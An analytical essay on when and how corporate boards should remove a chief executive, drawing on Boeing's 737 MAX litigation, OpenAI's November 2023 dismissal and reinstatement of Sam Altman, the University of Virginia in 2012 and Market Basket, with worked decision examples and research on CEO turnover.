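Dismissing Boeing's chief executive right after the first 737 MAX crash might not have prevented the second, because a successor would have needed time to find out what was wrong with the design. Grounding the plane would have prevented it, and the board had nearly nineteen weeks between the crashes to insist on that. When the danger is this urgent, directors should deal with the hazard first and decide later who should run the company.

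Boeing shareholders sued the directors for failing in their duty of oversight. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let that claim proceed but dismissed the claims against individual executives, Fortune (2021) reported. The shareholders alleged that the board had never made a good-faith effort to set up its own system for monitoring safety. If so, the directors had hardly begun to collect evidence when the first plane crashed. Zurn called the passengers and their families the primary victims, but the suit concerned the harm to Boeing, so the $237.5 million settlement went to the company.

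Boeing also agreed to reform its board. It created a committee of independent directors to oversee aerospace safety, separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant technical or safety knowledge. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and shareholders sued again.

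The shareholders lost this time. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, found that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting and that the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The directors had received many reports on a supplier's defective parts, repairs to earlier mistakes and missing records, but none had alerted them to continuing violations of the law or to a risk serious enough to require action. Nor had they ignored safety in favour of output. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

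The second case shows that a board waiting for an unmistakable warning may not get one before an accident. Boeing's directors were now receiving a great deal of information, but much of it had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout. One report, a month before the blowout, showed that employees had raised fewer concerns through the company's confidential reporting programme in 2023 than in 2022. That could have meant that the factories were getting safer or that workers had stopped speaking up.

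An AI company's directors would often have even less evidence to act on. Boeing could inspect and repair its remaining planes after each accident. Some of the disasters that AI safety researchers fear, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous virus, might leave no comparable chance to learn from the first one.

### Why boards usually wait

Most boards behave more like Boeing's in 2019 than like OpenAI's. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor tried to explain why large American companies dismiss only about 2% of their chief executives each year. In Taylor's model, directors gradually learn from a company's profits how able its chief executive is, and bear a cost if they replace him or her. The model matched the real dismissal rate only if the average board behaved as though a replacement would cost shareholders at least $200 million.

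Taylor concluded that most of this perceived cost reflected entrenchment rather than a real cost to shareholders. Entrenchment means that chief executives are hard to remove for reasons that have little to do with the company's interests. For instance, directors may be friends with the chief executive or dread the confrontation. In the model, shareholder value would be 3% higher without the perceived cost.

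The official rate probably understates how often boards act, because many chief executives who "retire" do so under pressure. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2021) estimates that between 38% and 55% of all departures would not have happened if the company had been doing well. This method doesn't require guessing which departures were voluntary. Boards are therefore less passive than the 2% figure suggests, but they are reacting to results that are already poor.

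Boards also react to results that the chief executive did not cause. Jenter and Fadi Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability of a forced departure doubled. Boards may find dismissal easier when everybody is already unhappy, even though a sensible board would not blame one chief executive for a slump that hit every competitor.

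These studies measured profits and share prices, not safety, so they are only indirect evidence about AI companies. Still, they help explain why early intervention on safety grounds is rare. A director who worries about a future accident usually has to act while the company is doing well. At OpenAI in November 2023, the financial measures that normally prompt a dismissal when they are weak were all strong.

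### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the clocks affect one another. Suppose directors think there is a 0.6 probability that their safety concern is sound. If it is, successfully dismissing the chief executive is worth 100. A failed attempt is worth −30 whether or not the concern is sound, because the chief executive returns with more power and the directors lose their seats. Doing nothing is worth zero.

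If the directors act now, they have a 0.3 chance of success. The expected value is

0.3 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.7 × 30 = 18 − 21 = −3

so acting now is slightly worse than doing nothing. The attempt would break even if its chance of success were one in three.

Now suppose that they spend two months preparing. They find a successor, have lawyers check the evidence and work out how to keep the company running. Their chance of success rises to 0.7, but the danger grows in the meantime, so success is worth 10% less. If nobody finds out, the expected value is

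0.7 × 0.6 × 90 − 0.3 × 30 = 37.8 − 9 = 28.8

Somebody may find out, however. Suppose that a leak ends the attempt and costs the same 30 as any other failure. If the probability of a leak is *q*, preparing is worth

(1 − *q*) × 28.8 − *q* × 30 = 28.8 − 58.8*q*

| Probability of a leak | Value of preparing first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8 |
| 0.1 | 22.9 |
| 0.3 | 11.2 |
| 0.49 | about 0 |
| 0.6 | −6.5 |

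With a leak risk of 0.3, preparing is clearly the best choice. Acting now is worse than doing nothing, and if the leak risk is above about 0.49, so is preparing. In that case, the directors should leave the chief executive in place and look for a less harmful way to reduce the danger.

Preparation also becomes less attractive if the danger is approaching faster, but it has to be approaching much faster before preparation stops being worthwhile. With a leak risk of 0.3, that happens when the delay destroys about 48% of the benefit. A board that expects a catastrophe within days could easily lose more than that by waiting. OpenAI's directors, who were worried about a pattern of behaviour going back years, probably would not have.

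The chance of success is the most dangerous number to misjudge. Directors who think they have a 0.9 chance if they act at once will value immediate action at 51 and see little reason to prepare. If their true chance is 0.3, acting at once is worth −3. OpenAI's directors seem to have made this kind of error, since they did not expect the dismissal to destabilize the company.

The example assigns zero harm to removing a leader who has done nothing wrong, even though the concern has a 0.4 chance of being mistaken. With a leak risk of 0.3, preparing to dismiss the chief executive would not be worthwhile if that harm exceeded about 57. The example also assumes that the directors learn nothing while they prepare. In practice, an inquiry might show that their concern was mistaken, and they could then drop the plan.

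## What to tell executives, staff and the public

OpenAI's directors could have prepared a full explanation of Altman's dismissal without much risk of a leak, because only they and their lawyers needed to see the draft. Instead they published two sentences about their reasons and added very little over the next five days.

A board can dismiss a chief executive without anyone else's consent, but the dismissal works only if other people cooperate. If the board gives them no reason they can assess, they have to decide whom to trust, and they usually know the chief executive better than they know the directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Many employees probably knew these two directors only by name.

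### Who needs to know what

The people affected by a dismissal have different decisions to make, so they need different information.

| Audience | What they must decide | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executives | Whether to support the decision in front of their teams | The main incidents, the evidence, and who is now in charge | Just before the announcement |
| Staff | Whether to stay | The reason in plain words, and what happens to their jobs and shares | At the announcement, in a meeting where they can ask questions |
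| Investors and partners | Whether to keep supplying money and computers | Whether there is any fraud or financial problem, and whether agreements still stand | Just before the announcement |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate | The legal basis for the decision and any suspected breach of the law | The same day, or earlier if the public is in danger |
| The public | Whether to trust the company and its products | A short reason with examples, and whether the products are safe | At the announcement |

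Deciding when to tell people is hardest with senior executives. If the board tells them early, one of them may warn the chief executive, but if it tells them late, they won't be able to answer their own teams' questions. The best time is probably just after the board has told the chief executive, because the vote is over by then and the board can call the other executives within an hour.

OpenAI's board hardly used that time. According to a post by Brockman reprinted in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), Altman joined a call at noon, Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19 and sent him a link to a second call at 12:23, and the announcement appeared at about the same time. As far as Brockman knew, the rest of the management team found out shortly afterwards, except for Murati, who had known since the night before. Microsoft had about a minute's notice. The executives who had to reassure their teams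 that afternoon had no time to prepare.

### The announcement, phrase by phrase

OpenAI titled its statement on Sam Altman's removal "OpenAI announces leadership transition". The board wrote that Altman "will depart" and thanked him for his "many contributions", as companies usually do when a resignation is agreed. But it also accused him of a lack of candour, so readers could tell that something serious had happened but not what.

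The board said it had acted after "a deliberative review process". The directors had discussed Altman intensively for weeks, so the claim had some basis. But most readers take a review to mean that someone has interviewed witnesses and heard the other side, and the directors had not asked Altman to respond. The phrase also encouraged people to expect findings that the board could show them.

The board's central charge was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no date, subject or example, so the charge could have meant anything from a concealed crime to a few forgotten emails. When the Associated Press (2023) asked what the alleged lack of candour was about, a company spokesperson did not immediately respond.

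The board next wrote that Altman's conduct was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". This was the core of the directors' case, but they did not explain that their responsibilities included overseeing safety, or that they believed he had misinformed them about safety reviews. Without that explanation, the complaint could look like a quarrel over manners. The board then said that it "no longer has confidence" in him, which was enough in law but gave readers only the directors' conclusion.

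The board's statement gave its reasons in two sentences totalling 45 words, and its paragraph on Murati's qualifications was twice as long. The board expressed "utmost confidence" in her and expected "a seamless transition", but replaced her two days later. It also announced that Brockman would stay at the company and report to the chief executive, although he had only just learned that he was off the board. He resigned that evening. The parts of the statement that employees could most easily check had proved wrong within a weekend, which gave them less reason to believe the rest.

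### Five days of denials

At a staff meeting after Altman's dismissal, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not dismissed Altman over malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called the dismissal a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Early on Monday, Emmett Shear, the new chief executive, wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He promised an investigation into how the dismissal came about.

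These denials were useful to customers, who needed to know that OpenAI had not hidden a dangerous product or a shortfall in its accounts. The WilmerHale review later supported the denials. But they weakened the board, because its special claim to overrule investors rested on its safety mission, and two senior executives had now told everyone that safety was not the reason it had acted. Nobody had explained the narrower point that a chief executive who misreports safety approvals weakens oversight even if every product is safe.

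The board also seemed undecided. SiliconANGLE's Saturday update cited a report that the directors had been willing to resign so that Altman could return, but had since "waffled". Altman messaged Murati that weekend to ask why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were so sure of their decision.

On Sunday the board made its clearest statement. According to Field, it called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The statement linked the dismissal to oversight more plainly than Friday's announcement had, but it still contained no example. The claim that there was only one path was also hard to believe after two days of reports about another. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently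 referring to the statement.

The directors explained themselves in private to Murati, who wrote to Altman that night that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She added that they "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". Altman therefore heard the directors' position from Murati, who hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

### How others filled the silence

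On the first evening, Brockman wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" and were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened". His post was more persuasive than the board's announcement because it contained times, names and a sequence of events that others could confirm. Employees also learned from it that even the company's president had received no proper explanation. Altman wrote warmly about his colleagues and did not dispute the charge against him, which he had little need to do because the board had given no specifics.

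McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice). Her account of the calls is secondhand. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but "coup" was a simple name for what employees had seen, a sudden removal planned in secret and presented without evidence. Hundreds of employees posted hearts or the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" in support of Altman.

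Some of the campaign was less spontaneous. Farrow and Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, urged Altman to be active on social media, and that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, sent a journalist negative information about the board.

Journalists tried to work out for themselves why the board had fired Altman. By Saturday SiliconANGLE had collected several theories: that he was moving too fast on safety, that OpenAI's for-profit and nonprofit sides had fallen out, that he had annoyed the directors at a recent developer conference, and that he had been discussing a chip venture without telling them. On Friday night, when the board still had time to answer, the technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote that the directors had "a lot of explaining to do". She wanted specifics, and evidence that they had warned Altman and given him a chance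 to change. "If not, it looks cloddish," she added.

Rumours about Altman's dismissal continued after the agreement for his return. On 22 November, reports linked the dismissal to Q*, a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. Toner later rejected that explanation.

According to The Slop, a news site, Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had never received a clear reason for the dismissal and that "there may have been some jealousy" on the board. He sided with Altman during the crisis, so he may have been hard to convince. But if the head of OpenAI's largest investor was still guessing at the directors' motives more than two years later, they had failed to explain their decision to one of the people who mattered most.

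### Why boards say so little

The directors had several possible reasons for saying so little, and some were better than others.

OpenAI's directors needed to protect the people who had spoken to them. Murati still worked at the company, and if Altman returned he would again be her boss. But the directors could have explained their decision without using her evidence. They knew first-hand about the ChatGPT launch, the misreported GPT-4 approvals and Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and could have published all of this without revealing that any executive had complained. Altman would have disputed some of it, but employees would at least have known what the argument was about.

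Directors may also worry about being sued for defamation. Under American law, a public figure such as Altman would have to prove that the directors made a false factual claim and either knew it was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A board that has checked its facts can therefore usually publish them. Much of Sutskever's memo was secondhand, so the directors had reason to be cautious about its contents, but they could still have described the incidents they had witnessed. They had already damaged Altman's reputation by accusing him of not being candid, without showing why they believed it.

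Lawyers often advise clients in a dispute to say as little as possible, because opponents can use any statement in court. That advice reduces the risk of losing a lawsuit, but at OpenAI the more urgent risk was that the staff would leave. Altman seems to have expected legal trouble, since he wrote to Murati that weekend about the possibility of "crazy lawsuits against me". A board should ask its lawyers which statements would be risky, then decide for itself whether saying nothing would be riskier.

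The directors may also have feared that a detailed list of their chief executive's alleged falsehoods could do more damage by frightening customers and the investors in the planned share sale. Once they began discussing his return, they had another reason to hold back, because publishing the list would have made it much harder to work with him again. This is a reason for a board to settle its explanation before the dismissal, since every detail it adds afterwards looks like an escalation.

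### What Toner and McCauley said later

In May 2024 Toner gave a much clearer explanation than the board had given in November. "We just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us," she said on the TED AI podcast, as Fortune reported, and she called this "completely unworkable" for a board. Her examples included the ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund and inaccurate information about safety processes. She said she could not share all her examples, but could discuss one because the press had already reported it widely. She was evidently still observing limits on what she could say six months later, but the examples she gave would have fitted into a short announcement.

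That month the two former directors also argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to regulate AI (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*). They wrote that if any company could have governed itself successfully, it would have been OpenAI. According to The Decoder, they accused Altman of resisting the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

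The directors drew a lesson for governments, but it only partly explains their own failure. Profit did give employees and investors a reason to want Altman back. But the directors had also asked them to accept a large loss without telling them why, and regulation would not have improved that announcement.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who had replaced Toner and McCauley, replied in The Economist that they did not accept these claims. They pointed out that both women had given "ample input" to the WilmerHale review, and regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

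The new board's statement that Sam Altman had been open with it was relevant to whether he should stay in the job, but it did not answer the accusation that he had been dishonest with the previous board. He had just lost and regained his job over that accusation, so he had a strong reason to be open with the new board. Readers could not consult the review either, because OpenAI had published only a summary. Both sides were asking the public to trust them about evidence it had not seen.

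At the 2026 trial, McCauley sorted the board's worries into three "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from senior leaders. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the process had begun when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. A pattern of behaviour is harder to explain than one scandal, but a board can describe it under a few headings like McCauley's, with one or two examples for each.

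Toner's testimony also suggests that the directors had relied on Murati to make their case. Murati had told the board that she would serve as interim chief executive only if it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati was watching to see which way things would go and had failed to see that she "had a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself". Toner said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had influenced the decision.

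Toner was right that Murati's support could have changed how employees saw the dismissal. But Murati has testified that she wanted Altman to stay, so she may have been unwilling to defend it. The directors should have found out before the vote whether she would. If not, they needed an explanation that could persuade employees without her support.

### The University of Virginia, June 2012

It is hard to tell how much of the revolt at OpenAI came from poor communication, because the employees also had a lot of money at stake. Nobody owned shares in the University of Virginia, yet its board reversed its badly explained removal of the president in little more than two weeks.

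Teresa Sullivan had been the university's president for nearly two years. Helen Dragas, who chaired its governing board, phoned or met the other members one by one to win support for removing her. Only one objected outright, and the board never met to discuss the removal. On 8 June, Dragas and her deputy, Mark Kington, told Sullivan they had a majority, asked her to resign and gave her a day to answer. She agreed, believing that a fight would harm the university.

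The announcement on 10 June referred to "a philosophical difference of opinion" between Sullivan and the board. Sullivan later told investigators that she had no idea what this meant, and that she and Dragas had chosen the phrase "because some reason was needed for the press release". AAUP's *College and University Governance* (2013) gives a detailed account, but it leans towards Sullivan's side because the AAUP is an association of professors that campaigns for a strong faculty role in running universities, and because the board declined to meet its investigators. The report does quote the board's messages at length.

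The faculty senate demanded a "full and candid explanation". Dragas replied that the board could not say more because employee evaluations were confidential. This was a poor reason, since the confidentiality mainly protected Sullivan, who soon published a fourteen-page defence of her record. Peter Kiernan, who chaired the business school's foundation, had told its trustees by email that the board wanted "strategic dynamism rather than strategic planning". He resigned from the foundation four days later.

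On 14 June the provost, John Simon, signed a statement calling the board's action "resolute and authoritative". Three days later he told a faculty meeting that he was no longer sure his beliefs matched the board's, and the senate voted no confidence in the board. About two thousand people attended a silent rally on 18 June. Kington resigned the next day, and the dean whom the board had named as interim president suspended talks about taking the job.

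Dragas gave ten detailed reasons on 21 June, eleven days after the announcement, but they did not help her case. One of her main complaints was that the university had no long-range plan, but when it appointed Sullivan, it had told her not to write one. Dragas also warned of a "coming tsunami" of online teaching, although several departments had been experimenting with it for years. She conceded that "we did the right thing, the wrong way". The governor threatened to ask for the whole board's resignation if it did not settle the matter, and on 26 June it voted unanimously to keep Sullivan. The board later described the process to the university's accrediting agency as "embarrassing and regrettable".

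The case supports the view that people resist a removal they cannot understand, even when they have no financial reason to resist it. Higher Ed Dive noted that the vague reasoning had left many people "flummoxed". But Dragas's ten reasons show that detail helps only if it is accurate. If she had written them down before 8 June and shown them to someone who knew the university well, she might have discovered how weak they were. OpenAI's directors had better evidence than Dragas, and drafting a full explanation would have helped them separate what they knew from what Murati had told Sutskever.

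### When an explanation would expose the witness

Suppose a board wants to dismiss its chief executive because a single executive has said that the chief executive is falsifying safety reports. The board has no evidence of its own, and only its source could have seen the documents. Any useful explanation of the dismissal would reveal the source, and if the dismissal failed, the source would be working for the person they had accused.

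A public summary would reach everybody, but it could give the witness away even without a name, because colleagues would know who had access to the reports. If the board removed enough detail to prevent that, the summary would be about as vague as "not consistently candid".

The board could instead show the evidence to a few senior executives in confidence and ask them to vouch for the decision. They know the company, and their teams may trust them more than they trust the directors. But they may be loyal to the chief executive or guess who the witness is, and any of them could leak the evidence. They may also refuse, as Murati did when she would not put her name to the directors' statement even after they took her through their reasons. An executive who hears the evidence and then stays silent can do more harm than one who never heard it, because staff will take the silence as a judgment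 against the decision.

An outside investigator is the best choice if there is time. The investigator can see the original documents, look for other witnesses and put the allegations to the chief executive without saying who made them. If other people confirm the story, it no longer depends on one exposed person. The board can then publish the investigator's conclusions, with enough of the evidence for readers to judge them. But an investigation takes weeks, and Shear's promise of one came far too late to calm OpenAI's staff, so the board has to appoint the investigator before it dismisses anyone. If the danger is too urgent to leave the chief executive in charge, the board can suspend him or her and give the true but limited reason that it has received a serious allegation and wants somebody independent to examine it.

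The board must also tell witnesses that it cannot guarantee secrecy. Sutskever took precautions with his memo, but Musk's lawyer questioned him about it under oath less than two years later, and in 2026 a jury heard about Murati's private messages. Before using a witness's evidence, directors should explain that a court may make it public and ask what the witness would be willing to say if that happened.

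Limited disclosure might have harmed Murati less than the directors feared. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently gave it to him herself. She told him that "constant panic" was causing "chaos and churn" and asked him to bring his concerns directly to her. He already knew she was critical of him, though not that her screenshots were going to the board. With her agreement, the directors could have kept the screenshots for an investigator and said only that senior executives had raised concerns about his leadership.

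## How employees, investors and partners can reverse a decision

A board may have to reverse a dismissal even if it explains the decision well. OpenAI's directors reversed their decision because they might otherwise have kept control of a company with almost no employees.

### What people without a vote can withhold

Employees can stop work or leave. The damage depends on how hard they are to replace, and few people know how to build the most advanced AI models. Investors can refuse to invest more, which matters most at a company that spends more than it earns. Suppliers can withhold computing power, and customers can move to a competitor.

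Each group's decision to stay also depends on what it expects the others to do. Investors do not want to fund a laboratory that has lost its researchers, researchers have less reason to stay if no investor will buy their shares, and customers may leave if they expect either group to go. A board can therefore lose the cooperation of all three in a weekend, even if no group would have left on its own.

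### Superstakeholders and amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes the plan sells anyway, because one refusal won't stop it. Managers who fear such a bid may start polluting first to keep control.

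The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that "superstakeholders" are a greater danger than shareholders. These are employees and suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits. Like shareholders, they gain when the company makes more money, but they can also stop it from operating.

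AI companies need expensive staff and computers before they have enough cash to pay for them, so they pay partly in shares, which creates superstakeholders. An employee paid only a salary has reason to prefer a cautious employer, since they could lose their job if a gamble fails and might gain nothing extra if it succeeds. Shares give the employee part of the gains from a successful gamble. AI researchers also have little fear of unemployment, because other companies want to hire them.

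The OpenAI share sale that Altman's dismissal had put at risk closed in February 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If the number of shares had stayed the same, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier price would have risen to about $2.8 million.

The chapter is openly speculative about what happened inside OpenAI, but its explanation of the directors' mistake is plausible. A board with no shareholders to answer to may not notice how strongly staff and suppliers feel. OpenAI's directors also did little to find out. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported from Toner's testimony that the board took no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers before the dismissal.

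### Investors and Microsoft in November 2023

OpenAI's investors could not remove a director, but they could make the dismissal cost employees money. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. Employees could see that they might lose a payout they expected within weeks.

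According to news reports that weekend, the investors seeking Altman's return included Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, and investors had drawn up a list of possible new directors. On Monday morning, after Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* listed a report that investors still hoped he would return to OpenAI if the board resigned.

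Microsoft had more power than the other investors because OpenAI ran on its computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to them. During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the 2026 trial he explained that "below" meant computing power, "above" meant Microsoft products such as Copilot, and "around" meant the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

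He said he had been trying to reassure customers who wondered what would happen if OpenAI disappeared. Windows Central quotes him as saying that Microsoft had "the data, IP rights, and all the capability". This also weakened the board, because any rich company could have offered OpenAI's researchers a salary, but Microsoft could also let them continue much of the same work.

Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had reportedly finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep the group together and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported.

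Accounts differ on whether the job offer caused the revolt. Fortune (2023) wrote that Nadella had "shrewdly forced the board's hand" by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. California Insider reported that Nadella testified he made the offer because many employees were already planning to quit.

The order of events supports part of each account. Efrati's *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won't Return* reports that dozens of employees announced internally on Sunday night that they were quitting, after Sutskever told them Altman would not return. The Information reported Microsoft's announcement at 12:17 on Monday morning and the staff letter at 6:49. Some people were therefore ready to leave before Microsoft's public offer, but the threat by almost the whole company became public only after it.

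Microsoft preferred an intact OpenAI, with Altman back in charge, to employing all of OpenAI's staff, and a convincing offer to hire them made that outcome more likely. Under their agreement, OpenAI shared 20% of its revenue with Microsoft, which had made $9.5 billion in sales from OpenAI by March 2025, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella testified that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft".

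### Counting the signatures

About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) signed the letter. An early report by Fortune (2023) put the number at more than 500 of 700 (at least 71%). Other counts range from 93% to 96%, and Brockman later recalled about 95%, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

The early and late figures are consistent because support grew quickly from a large majority to almost everyone. Journalists also used different estimates of staff size.

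### What the letter proves

Employees wrote in the letter that the directors did "not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and had undermined its mission. The letter showed that the directors could not rely on their own staff, which alone made the dismissal very hard to sustain. It is not evidence that 97% of employees believed Altman had been honest with the board, or even that they wanted him as chief executive.

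Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, signed it for another reason. She testified in May 2026 that she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she had understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". The Mendocino Voice reported that after he came back, she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

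Campbell left OpenAI because she thought it was abandoning safety, and she later testified for Musk, so she may remember her doubts as stronger than they were in 2023. But Sutskever and Murati, who had both supplied evidence against Altman, also signed the letter.

A hypothetical example shows how an outside job offer can unite a removed chief executive's supporters and doubters. Suppose one group of employees is large enough to decide the outcome. If they sign a petition for the chief executive's return, the chief executive comes back. If they don't, the company continues under a new leader, unless a rival has offered everyone a job, in which case their colleagues leave and the company breaks up.

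| Employee | Sign: the chief executive returns | Don't sign, no outside offer: the company continues without him | Don't sign, outside offer: the company breaks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Doubter | 6 | 10 | 2 |

Supporters of the chief executive do best by signing, with or without the offer. Without it, doubters do better by refusing, because they value the company at 10 under a new leader and at 6 if the chief executive returns. With the offer, they expect a refusal to end in a break-up, which they value at only 2, so they sign too, even though their opinion of the chief executive hasn't changed.

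In reality, doubters could not be sure that their colleagues would leave. If they put the probability of a break-up at *q*, refusing to sign is worth

2*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 8*q*

which is less than 6 when *q* is above one half. Each new signature makes a break-up look more likely, so the letter itself can persuade doubters to sign.

The offer also made signing less risky, because employees who signed and lost would still have a job. Refusing may have felt dangerous. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an obvious motive to discount the letter, but people who expected Altman back within days would have noticed who hadn't signed.

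Some support for Altman was certainly sincere, since dozens of people announced their resignations before Microsoft's offer became public. But the letter cannot show how many of the other signers agreed with them. A secret ballot would have been more informative if it had asked employees separately whether the board was right to dismiss him and whether they would leave if it did not take him back. Campbell's testimony suggests that some people would have answered yes to both, or at least not answered no to the first.

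### Market Basket, 2014 and 2025

Staff at Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, reversed the dismissal of their president even though they had no valuable shares and no offer of other jobs. The Demoulas family owned the company and had fought over it for decades. In June 2014 a board controlled by relatives of Arthur S. Demoulas, who held 50.5% of the shares, dismissed his cousin Arthur T. Demoulas as president. The board replaced him with two outside executives.

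Arthur T. was popular with employees, who had no union but received bonuses and contributions to a profit-sharing retirement plan. In July warehouse workers and drivers stopped delivering, and the fresh food shelves emptied. The company dismissed several managers who had helped organise the protests, but the protests grew. Customers shopped elsewhere and taped their receipts from other supermarkets to Market Basket's windows. In late August the rival side of the family agreed to sell its shares to Arthur T.'s side for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned to run the company.

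The workers had some financial interest in the result, since many feared that the new leadership would sell the company or take out cash that had supported their pay and benefits. But they risked their wages without a job offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff, so their walkout is better evidence of sincere support than a signature on the OpenAI employees' letter. The customers had even less to gain, apart from low prices.

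The case is a problem for the superstakeholder argument because staff can evidently defeat a board without owning shares. Their power comes from being hard to replace all at once and being able to act together. Shares can make them more willing to fight, and can also give them a reason to favour profit.

In May 2025 Market Basket's board moved against Arthur T. again. By then his three sisters, who had sided with him in 2014, together held a majority of the shares and supported the directors. The board put him on paid leave and accused him of planning a work stoppage, which he denied. It also suspended two of his children and several other executives while lawyers investigated. The board dismissed him in September after mediation failed, and asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm that the decision was valid.

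This time there was no companywide walkout. Many managers publicly supported him, but the stores stayed open and stocked. The board had acted before a protest could start and had removed some of the people best placed to lead one. It put a long-serving insider, Donald Mulligan, in charge and told staff that their bonuses and profit-sharing would continue, so workers who had feared for their pay in 2014 had less reason to strike.

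Ownership may have mattered even more. In 2014 the staff could win by making the business so unprofitable that one side of the family sold to the other. In 2025 Arthur T. needed his sisters to sell or change their minds, and a walkout would have hurt the shareholders but might not have persuaded them. Two attempts are too few to show which explanation matters more. The second board's success also does not show that its accusations were true, because suspending the organisers of a possible protest protects a bad decision as effectively as a good one.

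### Conflict of interest or a check on the board?

OpenAI's revolt can be seen as a conflict of interest. Staff and investors stood to lose money and Microsoft a partner, and together they defeated directors who had no shares. People outside the company would have borne much of the harm from an unsafe AI system, but they had no comparable leverage. If those who profit from a company can always reverse its safety decisions, its oversight body has little real power.

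The other view is that the staff corrected the board's mistake, and that someone needs to be able to stop a board that might destroy a company in error. The staff knew the company far better than its part-time directors, and many had worked with Altman every day. They had watched the board dismiss him without warning and fail to explain why. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would very likely have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report.

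Both views are partly right. The employees could judge whether they wanted to work for Altman, whether Murati or Shear could replace him, and whether the company would survive, so their revolt was strong evidence of how much the dismissal would harm the company. It was weak evidence about whether he had misled the directors, because most employees had not seen the evidence for that charge.

Employees do not always push for profit. In spring 2026, OpenAI staff pressed the company to clarify its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can accept unlimited donations). Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given it $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely,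 2026) uses internal messages to describe the staff's part in the dispute.

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven employees also gave more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules for leading AI companies. They are a tiny part of OpenAI's staff, and a post about a political fund costs a company much less than a delayed product. Transformer also reported that one of the fund's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", so the staff may have won less than they thought. Still, these employees were pressing for more caution, so a board with a safety concern that staff can understand may get support from some of them.

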